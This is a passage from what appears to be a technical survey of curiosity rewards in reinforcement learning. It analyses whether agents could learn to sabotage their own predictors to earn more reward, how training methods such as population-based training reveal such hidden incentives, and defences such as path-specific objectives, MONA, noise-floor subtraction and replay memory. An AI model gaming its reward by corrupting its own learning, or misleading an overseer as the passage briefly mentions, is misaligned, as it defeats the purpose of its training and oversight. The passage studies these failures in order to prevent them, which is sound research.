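where a larger n favours confident mistakes more strongly. On a fair coin toss, a predictor with 50% confidence would bring the agent between 0.25 and 0.5 on average for any n of 1 or more. A mistake made with near certainty brings almost 1, so noise is no longer the best source of reward. But a policy could in principle earn more by following a pattern until the predictor is sure of it and then breaking the pattern. Fernando and colleagues add every episode to a growing dataset and train the predictor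 on that. This helps to prevent forgetting, although it would not stop a policy from changing its behaviour to surprise the predictor.

Many systems also normalise the reward. Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of how much the total intrinsic reward varies, which keeps its size suitable for training the policy. Normalising doesn't remove any of the ways a policy can keep the predictor inaccurate. An action that produces twice as much error as another still earns twice as much reward, because both rewards are divided by the same number. If the predictor's errors all halved, the estimate would gradually fall too and bring the rewards back towards their former size.

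### Evidence that a policy can learn sabotage

There is good evidence that curious agents seek out noise, both where researchers planted a source of randomness and where they had added randomness for another reason. Bhaskara and Wang found that noise-seeking can make the world model worse. There is also good evidence that predictors forget, and that this can make a curiosity reward rise again. In those experiments, however, the forgetting was a side effect of training, and even a random policy caused it.

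No published experiment appears to show a policy learning to choose data because training on them would damage its own predictor. The argument that this could happen rests on the form of the reward and on small worked examples. Each part of the argument is plausible on its own: networks forget, the prediction error that returns earns reward, and reinforcement learning can discover sequences of actions that lead to reward later.

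An agent sabotages its predictor when it damages the predictor to get more reward later, as it does by pulling lever C. An agent that returns to a place because forgetting has made it rewarding again is only responding to existing damage. Researchers could test for sabotage by training two agents in an environment without randomness and rewarding both with the errors of a predictor trained only on the first agent's data. The second agent could then collect prediction errors but not influence them. If only the first agent learned to take the damaging action, and it stopped when the researchers gave the predictor a replay memory, it had probably learned to cause the damage for the later reward.

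## Which training methods act on the incentive

A policy can learn to damage its predictor only if its training links the damaging action to the later reward. Some training methods make this link and others don't, often because of choices engineers made for other reasons, such as saving computation. Two agents with the same curiosity reward and equally forgetful predictors can therefore behave differently.

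### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners whose own outputs change the data they receive later. Its main example is a system that recommends articles and gets credit for predicting which ones users will click. It can improve its score by making better predictions, or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict.

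In their vocabulary, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would acquire the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves in the rewarded way.

The three-lever example contains an incentive to pull lever C, because alternating C and A earns more than pulling A alone. Whether training reveals that incentive depends on how the agent learns. An agent may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive because its network is too small or its training too short, so never sabotaging its predictor is only weak evidence that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed.

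### Worse predictions now, easier data later

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so predicting zero for each gives the lowest expected error. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other is certain to be zero at the next step.

A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes the other number's entire variance at the next step. If that variance would have been 1, the learner accepts about 0.25 more error now to avoid 1 later, so it has an incentive to predict badly.

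Gradient descent doesn't act on the incentive. It compares each prediction with the number that came up and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. This calculation leaves out the prediction's effect on later numbers, so training pushes both predictions towards zero. Krueger and colleagues found that learners trained this way almost never exploited the effect.

The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, the program replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, then varies settings such as the learning rate. A learner whose prediction happens to exceed 0.5 can have a lower total error than the others, and the program then copies it. With large populations, learners often ended up making the bad prediction. The researchers had only added a second process that selected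 learners by the same measure of success.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The other test uses reinforcement learning. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this test, the agent plays against its own previous action, and the rewards are as follows.

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
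|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the agent's immediate reward and subtracts 1 from its reward at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent was supposed to consider only its immediate reward and learn to defect. Cooperation was a sign that the training had revealed an incentive the researchers meant to hide.

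Krueger and colleagues found that agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method learned to defect, as intended. With population-based training, which they tested on populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, agents often cooperated, especially in large populations and when the program selected learners at short intervals.

Selection over a long interval favours agents that do well over many steps, but cooperation also appeared when the program selected learners after every step. This is likely because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector earns −0.5. One step's reward is then enough to favour the cooperators. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over an interval without access to this correlation, cooperation appeared only for intervals longer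 than one step.

Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, sometimes learned to cooperate without any outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time and its estimates for both actions stayed near −0.07. In the other 20, it learned to defect. When an agent usually repeats its last action, its estimates mostly average the rewards for repeated cooperation and repeated defection, so cooperating looks better than it is for the next reward alone. These runs started the agent with an invented memory of defecting twice and set its first state to "cooperated". Without this setup, it always learned to defect.

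### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so it gains no advantage over its rivals.

Context swapping brought the results of both tests close to those without an outer loop, and all the Q-learning agents learned to defect. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

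Context swapping failed as a remedy in a simulation of article recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce this drift. The copies of the environment had come to differ, so a recommender that suited the users in one copy might not suit those in the next.

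These experiments date from 2020 and used very small learners. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the recommendation simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* and found that context swapping reduced drift at first but increased it later. Moving between groups of users slowed the recommender's learning but eventually made it more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often. They also note that each learner returns to the same copy after a fixed number of steps, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

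*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares recommenders on the same group of users. One trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement drove the users' preferences to a single point, and one that considered only immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree. *Prospective Learning* (2024) deliberately revealed such an incentive by using a variant of Q-learning to build a predictor for problems in which its own predictions affect future data. None of these tests used a curiosity reward, so applying the results to curious agents is an inference from how each training method works.

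### Whether today's data can change tomorrow's reward

Training can act on a curious agent's incentive to keep its world model wrong if it can account for how data collected now will change later rewards. Five common training setups differ in whether they can do this.

**Choosing for the next reward only.** *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes early curious robots with one network that predicted what would happen and another that predicted the first network's errors. At each step, the robot chose the action with the largest predicted error. Such a robot would never choose lever C, whose predicted error is zero, so its behavior would not reveal the incentive to cause forgetting.

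The Q-learning result is a reason for some caution when an agent instead learns from averages of past rewards. Lever C would still be safe, because pulling it never directly earns a reward. The risk would come from an action that damages the predictor and also earns more reward when the predictor is already damaged, much as cooperating earns more after earlier cooperation.

A policy-gradient method with a long horizon adds up the discounted rewards that follow each action and makes actions with high totals more likely. If the predictor trains after every step, the high error on A that follows a pull of C counts towards C's total, so the method acts on the incentive.

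The horizon need not be long. Suppose the agent has already learned A and can choose between pulling C, A, A and pulling B three times. With discount factor γ, the two options are worth

γ + γ²/2 for C, A, A, and (1 + γ + γ²)/4 for B, B, B

The sabotage pays once γ exceeds about 0.3, and discount factors in practice are often near 0.99.

The connection weakens if the predictor trains less often. With updates every 400 steps, as in the robot system of Zarifis and colleagues, and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward one cycle later counts about 1.8% as much as an immediate one. An action just before an update could still get nearly full credit for its effect. However, many programs add up rewards only to the end of a batch and estimate the rewards that would follow. That estimate can include the effect of damage only if the damage tends to occur alongside something the agent observes, such as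 its position.

**Planning with a frozen predictor.** *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, a system that trains its policy on imagined experience. In each round, the program trains a world model and five smaller predictors on all the data collected so far. It then trains the policy inside the world model, rewarding it for reaching states on which the five predictors disagree. Finally, the policy collects real data for the next round.

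Sekar and colleagues designed the system to seek out situations it expects to be new, instead of returning to places that were surprising when it last saw them. The design also hides the incentive to cause forgetting, because the predictors don't train during imagined experience and so an imagined action cannot change their weights. A planner that used prediction error in the same way would assign a reward of 1 to every imagined pull of lever A and 0 to lever C, so it would never plan to pull C. The disadvantage is that a second imagined visit gets as much reward as the first, although the real predictor would have learned from the first.

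A planner with a frozen predictor can still detect the incentive if it also has a network that learns from real experience to forecast the predictor's future errors. The self-model of Haber and colleagues makes such forecasts. If the world model is learning during the recorded sequences, such a network could learn that errors on A are larger after C.

The planner must also ignore that its later choices will depend on a retrained predictor. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse agents that judge future outcomes by their current reward function even though that function may change. An agent that considers how the change will affect its later actions may have a reason to preserve the current function. An agent that plans as if it would keep following the current function has no such reason, as long as the function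 affects nothing else in the environment and rewards only the environment's states. For a curious agent, preserving the current reward function would mean preventing the predictor from learning. Plan2Explore avoids this incentive because it plans as if the function will stay the same.

**Showing the policy how its reward is changing.** A curiosity reward for the same observation changes as the agent learns, and an agent that sees only its surroundings cannot tell why. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) solves this by giving the policy the quantities that determine the reward. For example, an agent that earns more for visiting places it has rarely been also receives a map of how often it has visited each place. The reward is then a fixed function of what the agent observes.

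This made exploration more effective. In a maze whose goal was 75 coordinated actions away, three of the learning methods came close to the best possible performance only with the extra input. One of the three already had a memory that it could in principle have used to keep count. When the researchers gave trained agents a false map that marked every square but one as visited, the agents went straight to the unmarked square.

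Visit counts only rise, so these agents could not make a familiar place count as new. But an agent can raise a predictor's error. A policy given the current error on A could learn to pull A when the error was high and C when it was low, earning 0.5 per pull in the long run. A policy with no information about the error or its own last action could only choose each lever with a fixed probability. Its best strategy would be to pull C about 41% of the time and A otherwise, for an average of 0.34. That is still more than the 0.25 from lever B, so withholding the information weakens the incentive for sabotage but does not remove it. Creus Castanyer and colleagues note that prediction-error rewards also change as the predictor's weights change, but their experiments used other exploration rewards.

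**Selecting learners by total intrinsic reward.** An outer loop that selects learners this way, such as population-based training, can act on the incentive even if each policy considers only its next reward. It would copy the learners that had accumulated the most prediction error, including those that had repeatedly damaged their predictors by chance.

The outer loop could also keep the predictor wrong through its choice of the predictor's learning rate alone. An agent earns more intrinsic reward from a learnable event when its predictor learns slowly, and the most when the predictor doesn't learn at all. An outer loop that tuned the predictor to maximize total intrinsic reward would therefore tend to turn off the predictor's learning. Engineers can avoid this by selecting learners on a task score or on the predictor's accuracy on data the agents did not collect.

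Context swapping might help here if policies were moved between predictors instead of environments. If a policy damaged a predictor, the next policy would then get the extra reward. But the predictors could diverge, as the groups of users did, and a policy trained with one might explore badly with another.

### Reinforcement without foresight

An agent can learn to make its predictor forget without understanding that it forgets. Suppose the agent has reduced its error on A to 0.125 and happens to pull C while exploring at random, which makes the predictor forget A. If the agent then pulls A, its discounted reward for the two pulls is 0.9 with γ = 0.9, whereas pulling A twice would have earned about 0.18. A policy-gradient method therefore makes C more likely in that situation.

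Old rewards can have a similar effect. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that an exploration reward can still influence an agent's estimate of an action's value after the reward has faded. So the agent may keep returning to a familiar place. If other training has raised the predictor's error there in the meantime, the visit earns reward again and renews the estimate.

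Such effects are hard to detect because they are delayed. *RL-IF* (2026) traces how a single piece of experience affects a reinforcement learner, directly through the weight update and indirectly through the data the changed policy then collects. In a simulated lunar landing, two pieces of experience looked harmful over a short period but proved beneficial in the long run. That agent was learning an ordinary task, but the same difficulty would arise in identifying which of a curious agent's actions had damaged its predictor.

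### Errors that already exist

Hiding the incentive to create errors doesn't make existing errors any less attractive to the agent. Oudeyer and colleagues give the example of a robot that repeatedly runs fast into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce. The robot keeps doing this even though it considers only the next error. An agent that looks only one step ahead would get stuck on lever B in the same way.

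The same applies to errors caused by forgetting. A one-step chooser in Hwang and colleagues' grid would have no incentive to make its predictor forget the starting square, but if it got the chance, it would return there for the reward from the renewed error. The visit would usually help the predictor, which would train on the square again.

Shortening the horizon also hinders exploration, since Haber and colleagues' agents learned to bring two objects together only when they looked far ahead. A longer horizon helps an agent set up informative experiments, but it also lets the agent earn reward by setting up lapses in its predictor's memory.

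### Drawing the path from action to reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams to work out which parts of a system an agent could gain by influencing. A diagram contains the agent's decision, its reward and the other relevant quantities, with arrows from causes to effects. For a prediction-error reward, two paths matter:

action → observation → reward now

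action → observation → training data → predictor's weights → later reward

The agent has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive over the predictor's weights if replacing them with the weights some other action would have produced would change the expected reward under every optimal policy. Everything else in this test still follows from the action the agent actually took. They prove that a diagram allows for such an incentive over a quantity exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that quantity to the reward. The second path above is such a chain.

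The diagram doesn't prove that a particular agent will gain from influencing its predictor. Everitt and colleagues explain in their work on reward tampering that an arrow means only that one quantity may depend on another, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one. The diagram also doesn't distinguish learning from forgetting, because the same chain of arrows represents both the fall in reward after the agent learns A and the rise after it pulls C.

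*MONA* (2025) proposes rewarding each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval of where it is likely to lead. The paper proves that an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while an agent trained with MONA has no such incentive beyond the current step. The MONA agent may still gain by misleading the overseer. A curious agent trained this way could follow a long plan if the overseer judged the plan informative, but it would earn nothing from the predictor's later errors.

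### Cutting the path

The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues leave the agent free to plan ahead but give it no credit for effects that pass through a chosen part of the system. They call this part the delicate state, meaning something that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. In simplified form, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

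expected value of U(a, Z(ā))

Here U is the total reward and Z(ā) is the delicate state as it would have been under a default action ā. The agent's real action may still change the delicate state, but the change does not count in the calculation.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, which is worth 10, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. When the person's position is the delicate state, the agent assumes that the short path will stay blocked and takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

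Farquhar and colleagues estimated the delicate state in three ways: holding it at its current value, applying a rule for how it normally changes, and simulating what would happen under a default policy. In the recommendation simulation, all three slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. The drift did not stop, because even a recommender that chose topics at random changed what its users liked. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system also does little harm by accident. A predictor that forgets under a random policy fails that condition, so engineers would still need something like a replay memory.

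For a curious agent, the delicate state would be the predictor's weights. If the program calculates all 20 rewards with the starting weights, each pull of lever A earns 1 and each pull of lever C earns nothing, so the agent pulls A every time and the real predictor learns it almost perfectly. But with ten levers like A, each with its own lamp, the agent would have no reason to try more than one, because its total reward would be 20 however it divided its pulls. The ordinary reward, by contrast, favours spreading the pulls across the levers.

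A default policy has the same drawback. Suppose the program rewards the agent for the errors of a second predictor that trains only on data from random pulls of A, B and C. This predictor keeps forgetting A, and in the long run its average error on A is 2/3, compared with 0.25 on B and 0 on C. The agent would pull A, train its own predictor well, and then keep pulling A, because nothing it learned would reduce the second predictor's errors.

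Curiosity depends on the path that the objective removes, because the agent is supposed to change its predictor and the resulting fall in reward sends it elsewhere. Engineers can restore part of this effect by freezing the weights for short periods and updating them in between, as Plan2Explore does from round to round. With an update after every two pulls, the agent would move on to a new lever after each update. However, the agent must not count rewards from after the next update, or it could again gain reward by damaging the predictor.

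Freezing the weights is no help when the reward is learning progress, which would be zero at every step if the weights never changed.

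## Subtracting the noise floor

Engineers can also change the reward and leave the training method as it is. The most direct change is to pay the agent only for error above the noise floor:

r = e(w) − floor

A model that wrongly expected a fair coin to favour heads would then bring the agent reward only until it learned the true odds. But the agent observes only the total error, so it must estimate the noise floor.

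### Predicting the variance

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, gave the world model a second output. For each number in the next observation, the network predicts a mean μ and a variance σ², which measures how widely the outcome will scatter around that mean. The reward is the squared error minus the predicted variance:

r = ‖s′ − μ‖² − η Σσ²

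Here s′ is the actual observation and η sets how much of the variance to subtract. The network learns both outputs by minimising, for each number,

(s′ − μ)²/σ² + λ log σ²

Predicting a large variance shrinks the first term where errors are large, and the second term keeps the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. The two terms balance when σ² equals the average squared error divided by λ. At λ = 1, the predicted variance settles at the model's average squared error for that input, whatever the cause. This equals the noise floor only if the model has finished learning. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, criticize widely used uncertainty estimates on similar grounds, arguing that a model's systematic errors cause the estimates to overstate the noise and understate the reducible error.

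Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested the reward in MiniGrid, a set of simple simulated rooms, where one action filled about half of the next observation with random values. This noise hardly affected their agent, while an agent rewarded for raw error visited far fewer states. The result depended on λ. The 2022 conference version, *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, reports that with λ = 0.1, which pushes the predicted variance towards ten times the squared error, the agent found 100 new states without the noise and 92 with it. With λ = 1, it found 85 without the noise and 5 with it.

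The researchers also found a source of randomness built into the game Bank Heist, where the banks move to random places whenever the player's car enters or leaves a maze. An agent using Pathak and colleagues' reward kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also could not predict. Its game score rose as it covered less of the maze. After the researchers subtracted the predicted variance, the agent explored more of the maze but scored poorly.

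Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, retested the method against their own and got worse results. In a task with predictable and random pairs of images, the variance-subtracting reward took about 400 training steps to fall to zero for both kinds, and until then it favoured the random pairs. In a simulated car task, the agent reached 33.0% of the possible combinations of position and speed. When they added an action that froze the car and showed random observations, the agent reached 13.2%.

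### From the whole history to one step

Bhaskara and Wang subtract the noise floor for a different reason. Their concern is that neither of Schmidhuber's 1991 rewards, the raw error and the drop in that error after one update, discourages damage to earlier learning. In a blog post on the work, they write that such rewards encourage "local learning, not global learning".

Their method, Curiosity-Critic, starts from a reward for improvement over everything the agent has visited. Let eᵢ(w) be the error of a model with weights w on the agent's i-th step, and let wₜ be the weights just before the model trains on step t. The reward is

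rₜ = Σ [eᵢ(wₜ) − eᵢ(wₜ₊₁)], summed over all steps i up to t

If training on the latest step makes the model worse at predicting earlier steps, the reward falls and may become negative. A repeated step counts once for each time the agent has taken it. Computing this reward directly would be very slow because the program would have to re-evaluate the model on the whole history after every update. A run of 35,000 steps would need more than 600 million evaluations.

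The sum over a whole run is much simpler, provided that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Consider the third step of a five-step run. It enters the reward at steps 3, 4 and 5, and contributes

[e₃(w₃) − e₃(w₄)] + [e₃(w₄) − e₃(w₅)] + [e₃(w₅) − e₃(w₆)] = e₃(w₃) − e₃(w₆)

The errors in between cancel. The same happens for every step, so the total for a run of T steps is

Σ [eₜ(wₜ) − eₜ(w_T₊₁)], summed over all steps t

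Each step contributes the model's error when the agent took it, minus the final model's error on the same step. This result is exact when γ = 1. A lower discount factor adds a negative term, which at every step subtracts a fraction (1/γ − 1) of the model's current total error on earlier steps, or about 1% at γ = 0.99. Bhaskara and Wang remove this term by letting γ approach 1, because they want an accurate model at the end of training rather than reward soon.

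The final model doesn't exist yet when the agent needs its reward. Bhaskara and Wang therefore replace the final model's error with the average error, over the possible random outcomes, of a model that has trained until it stops improving. For an ideal model, this average is the noise floor. The reward is again the current error minus a floor, and the program can compute it from one step.

### The critic

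A second, smaller network called the critic estimates the noise floor. After the world model trains on a new observation, the program measures the world model's error on that observation again. The critic trains to predict this remaining error from the agent's situation. The reward is the world model's error before the update minus the critic's prediction.

Bhaskara and Wang expect the critic to learn faster than the world model because it predicts one number instead of a whole observation. In their account, if the critic sets the floor too low in a noisy place, the agent earns reward there and keeps returning, which gives the critic more examples until its estimate rises.

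An estimate that is too high doesn't correct itself in this way. If the critic overestimates the floor in a learnable place, the reward there falls, so the agent has less reason to return and the critic gets fewer examples from that place. Overestimates are likely early in training, when the error remaining after one update is still far above the floor.

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) encountered a related difficulty with *DEUP*, which also trains a second network to predict a model's errors and subtracts an estimate of the noise. A large error at a data point usually shrinks once the model trains on that point, so the second network learns from out-of-date examples. They found that the second network needed extra information about the data the model had already seen, such as how densely those data covered the area around a point. The critic in Curiosity-Critic does not receive this information.

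### A grid that is half noise

Bhaskara and Wang tested their reward on a 30 by 30 grid. Each of the 450 cells in the left half has a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and neighbouring cells have shifted copies of one another's patterns. Cells in the right half show a new random pattern at every visit. The agent starts just inside the noisy half and moves one cell at a time, while the world model learns to predict each cell's pattern from its row and column.

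The researchers ran each method for 35,000 steps with five random seeds and measured the model's average error on the learnable half. The table lists these errors, and its last column shows the share of time the agent spent in the learnable half near the end of training. RND is random network distillation, and the visit-count reward is 1/√N for a cell visited N times.

| Reward | Final error | Late steps in learnable half |
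|---|---|---|
| Error minus true floor | 1.736 | 95.3% |
| Error minus critic's estimate | 1.858 | 70.9% |
| Error minus a running average for each cell | 1.912 | 32.0% |
| RND, given the cell's position | 2.220 | 52.8% |
| None (random moves) | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.939 | 32.2% |
| Visit count | 5.588 | 58.7% |
| RND, given the pixels | 6.842 | 1.3% |
| Raw prediction error | 7.114 | about 0% |

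The critic's worst run ended with an error of 1.975, lower than the best run of any method that neither estimated the floor nor was given it. The critic's average error also fell below 3 sooner, after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for the better version of RND and 34,400 for one-step progress. On the noisy cells, its estimate came within 5% of the true floor by step 400.

Every method trained the same kind of world model, so the differences in results come from the rewards. The test shows that subtracting the floor can keep an agent away from pure noise, and that a small network can learn the floor in time to be useful. Bhaskara and Wang call the grid "deliberately a toy", and they have not tested the method on camera images or video games. Random moves did well partly because the grid has no walls, so a wandering agent soon reaches the learnable half. Each cell is either perfectly predictable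 or completely random, which makes the two kinds easier to separate than in most environments.

Time spent in the learnable half does not explain the ranking. The visit-count agent spent more of its late steps there than the randomly moving agent, yet its model's error was more than twice as high. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor result to time wasted on noisy cells, but the random agent spent more time there. Another possible cause is that training on noisy cells overwrote what the world model had learned elsewhere, since it trained once on each new observation and had no replay memory. The researchers did not measure such forgetting.

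The experiment also can't show whether the reward removes the incentive to cause forgetting, because the agent was unlikely to act on that incentive. It moved at random 30% of the time and otherwise moved to the neighbouring cell with the highest running average of reward. This policy gave an action no credit for later rewards at other cells, so the agent would not have learned to visit one cell in order to raise the error at another.

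### The levers again

The three-lever example has a learnable lever A, a random lever B and a lever C that makes the model forget A. Bhaskara and Wang do not analyse a case like this, but their formulas can score any order of pulls. The table compares error minus the true floor with the total improvement over the whole history, at γ = 1.

| 20 pulls | Error minus floor | Improvement over history | Error on A afterwards |
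|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 2 | 2 | about 0.000001 |
| B every time | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, C, A and so on, ending with A | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| A, C, A, C and so on, ending with C | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C eight times, then A four times | 9.9 | 9.1 | 0.06 |

Subtracting the noise floor removes all the reward for lever B, whose error of 0.25 is pure noise, but none of the reward for alternating C and A. Levers C and A are predictable, so their floors are zero and the agent earns the same reward as it would from raw prediction error. The best possible total is still 10.5, which the agent gets by pulling A twice before each reset.

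The reward for improvement over the whole history does penalize the agent for damage. Suppose the agent has pulled A n times and the error on A is 0.5. Pulling C raises the error to 1 on all n of those visits, which reduces the agent's reward by 0.5n. The next pull of A halves the error again, but there are now n + 1 visits to improve, so the agent receives 0.5(n + 1). Each round of damage and repair therefore gives the agent a net reward of 0.5.

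The agent loses that profit if it stops with the model damaged, as the fourth row shows. It can avoid the loss by learning A properly at the end, as it does in the last row. That schedule scores at least as high as any other order of 20 pulls. It earns more than four times as much as steady learning and leaves a fairly accurate model, but the model is wrong about A for most of the run. An engineer who needed the model only at the end might object only to the wasted pulls.

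Discounting would eventually stop the cycle from yielding a net reward. With γ = 0.99, this happens once the agent has pulled A 99 times, because the growing penalty for C comes one step before the reward for repair. Letting γ approach 1 removes this limit. The agent's only remaining penalty is for worsening the final model, and replacing that model's error with a fixed floor, which the agent can't change, removes it. The replacement assumes that the model converges, but a model caught in the cycle never converges.

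### When the estimate absorbs the forgetting

Real systems subtract an estimate of the noise floor, which can change how much reward the agent gets from the cycle. When the agent alternates C and A, the error on A is always 1 before the update and 0.5 after it. Curiosity-Critic's critic trains on the error after the update, so its estimate for A would settle near 0.5 if nothing overwrote the critic itself. Ten pulls of A would then give a total reward of about 5, which is still more than the agent could get by learning A once.

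Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method predicts a variance that tracks the error before the update. With λ = 1, the predicted variance would settle at 1, and the agent would get no reward from the cycle. But the agent would then treat A as noise, even though its model could learn A in a few pulls, and would have no reason to go back and correct its model.

Lahlou and colleagues describe an estimate of the noise floor that doesn't depend on the model's errors. If a learner can repeat the same action in the same situation, it can use the variance of the outcomes as the floor. Lever A always turns the lamp on, so its variance is zero however badly the model predicts it. The estimate correctly identifies A as learnable, but it also lets the agent earn the full 10 from the cycle. Such an estimate is hard to obtain in a changing environment, where the agent may never see exactly the same situation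 twice.

The floor can also come from a separate model. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) chooses examples for supervised learning by training a model on held-out data and subtracting that model's error from the learner's. *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares an agent's world model with a frozen copy from the end of the previous task. It rewards the agent for visiting states that the old copy predicts better than the current model, so that the agent relearns what it has forgotten. If the old copy had learned A, pulling C would make A eligible for this bonus again, so the bonus can also give a far-sighted policy an incentive to cause the forgetting it is meant to repair.

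### Clipping brings back some of the noise

The floor is an average, so the error on a single random outcome can be below it, making the reward negative, even when both the model and the floor are exactly right. Bhaskara and Wang regard negative rewards only as temporary effects of a noisy or early estimate. If the program replaces negative rewards with zero, as Curiosity-Critic does and as Mavor-Parker and colleagues did in MiniGrid, the agent still gets some reward for randomness, even with a perfect floor.

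Suppose a lever turns the lamp on one time in ten. The best prediction is 0.1, which gives a squared error of 0.81 when the lamp comes on and 0.01 when it stays off, or 0.09 on average. Subtracting this noise floor of 0.09 leaves rewards of 0.72 and −0.08, which average zero over many pulls. If the program changes −0.08 to 0, the average rises to 0.072, which is 80% of the average reward without subtraction. This problem doesn't appear in the grid, because a model that predicts 0.5 for every random pixel is wrong by exactly 0.5 each time, so its error always equals the floor.

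### Adding a replay memory

A replay memory addresses the fault that remains after subtracting the noise floor. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) studied an agent that learned a series of tasks while its world model kept training on old data. The policy repeatedly forgot one of the tasks. In three runs, the final world model's ability to distinguish that task's successful steps from unrewarded ones was 99%, 106% and 101% of what it had been just after learning the task. These figures measure reward prediction, so they don't show that the model predicted observations equally well.

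If the model never forgets and the noise floor is exact, the agent in the three-lever example can earn a total reward of at most 2 over 20 pulls, and it earns that by learning A.

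## Learning progress and what each way of measuring it pays for

Learning-progress methods reward the agent for reducing its world model's error, not for the error itself. This seems to remove the incentive to keep the model wrong, because the agent gets no reward unless the model improves. The program also doesn't need to estimate the noise floor, which is about the same before and after an update and cancels when the program subtracts one error from the other.

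The argument is sound if the program measures every improvement and every setback on the same data. But most practical measures test only part of what the model has learned, and some let the agent earn reward for the same improvement many times.

### Progress on a fixed test

Suppose engineers have a set of test observations that the agent cannot change. Let E₀ be the model's error on this set before training, E₁ its error after one update, and so on. If the reward for each update is the fall in this error, the total over n updates is

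(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (Eₙ₋₁ − Eₙ) = E₀ − Eₙ

The errors in between cancel when the rewards are added up. An update that raises the error by 0.5 gives a reward of −0.5, and reversing that increase later gives a reward of only 0.5, for no net gain. With no discounting, the agent does best by making the model as accurate on the test set as it can by the end.

A discount factor γ below 1 changes the sum slightly. Over a long run, the return is

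E₀ − (1 − γ)(E₁ + γE₂ + γ²E₃ + …)

The part after E₀ is a weighted average of all the later errors, in which earlier errors count for more. Lowering any of these errors therefore raises the return.

An agent can still get a small positive return by learning and then forgetting. If its error falls from 1 to 0.5 and then rises back to 1, the two rewards are together worth 0.5 − 0.5γ, or 0.005 at γ = 0.99, because the penalty comes one step later than the gain. But the agent would do better to keep what it learned. Repeating this cycle forever is worth about 0.25, while steadily learning lever A of the three-lever example is worth about 0.99. If the agent damages a good model and then repairs it, it loses 0.005.

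Engineers can remove even this small return by discounting the second error as well:

r = Eₜ − γEₜ₊₁

The discounted total over n steps is then E₀ − γⁿEₙ, which approaches E₀ as n grows, whatever the agent does. This is a case of a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a task's reward, where Φ is any function of the state, never changes which policy is best. Here Φ is the negative test error, and the state has to include the model's weights.

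The corrected reward gives the agent no reason to damage its model, but no reason to improve it either. At γ = 0.99, an agent whose error stays at 1 forever receives 0.01 at every step, which adds up to 1 after discounting. An agent that learns everything at once gets the same total, because it receives 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless more is known about the environment. A curiosity reward is supposed to change what the agent does, so it can't come with a guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

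The corrected reward may still affect an agent while it is learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given such a reward makes the same updates as one that starts with different estimates of each action's value. Good starting estimates can speed up learning, but they don't create a lasting motive to explore.

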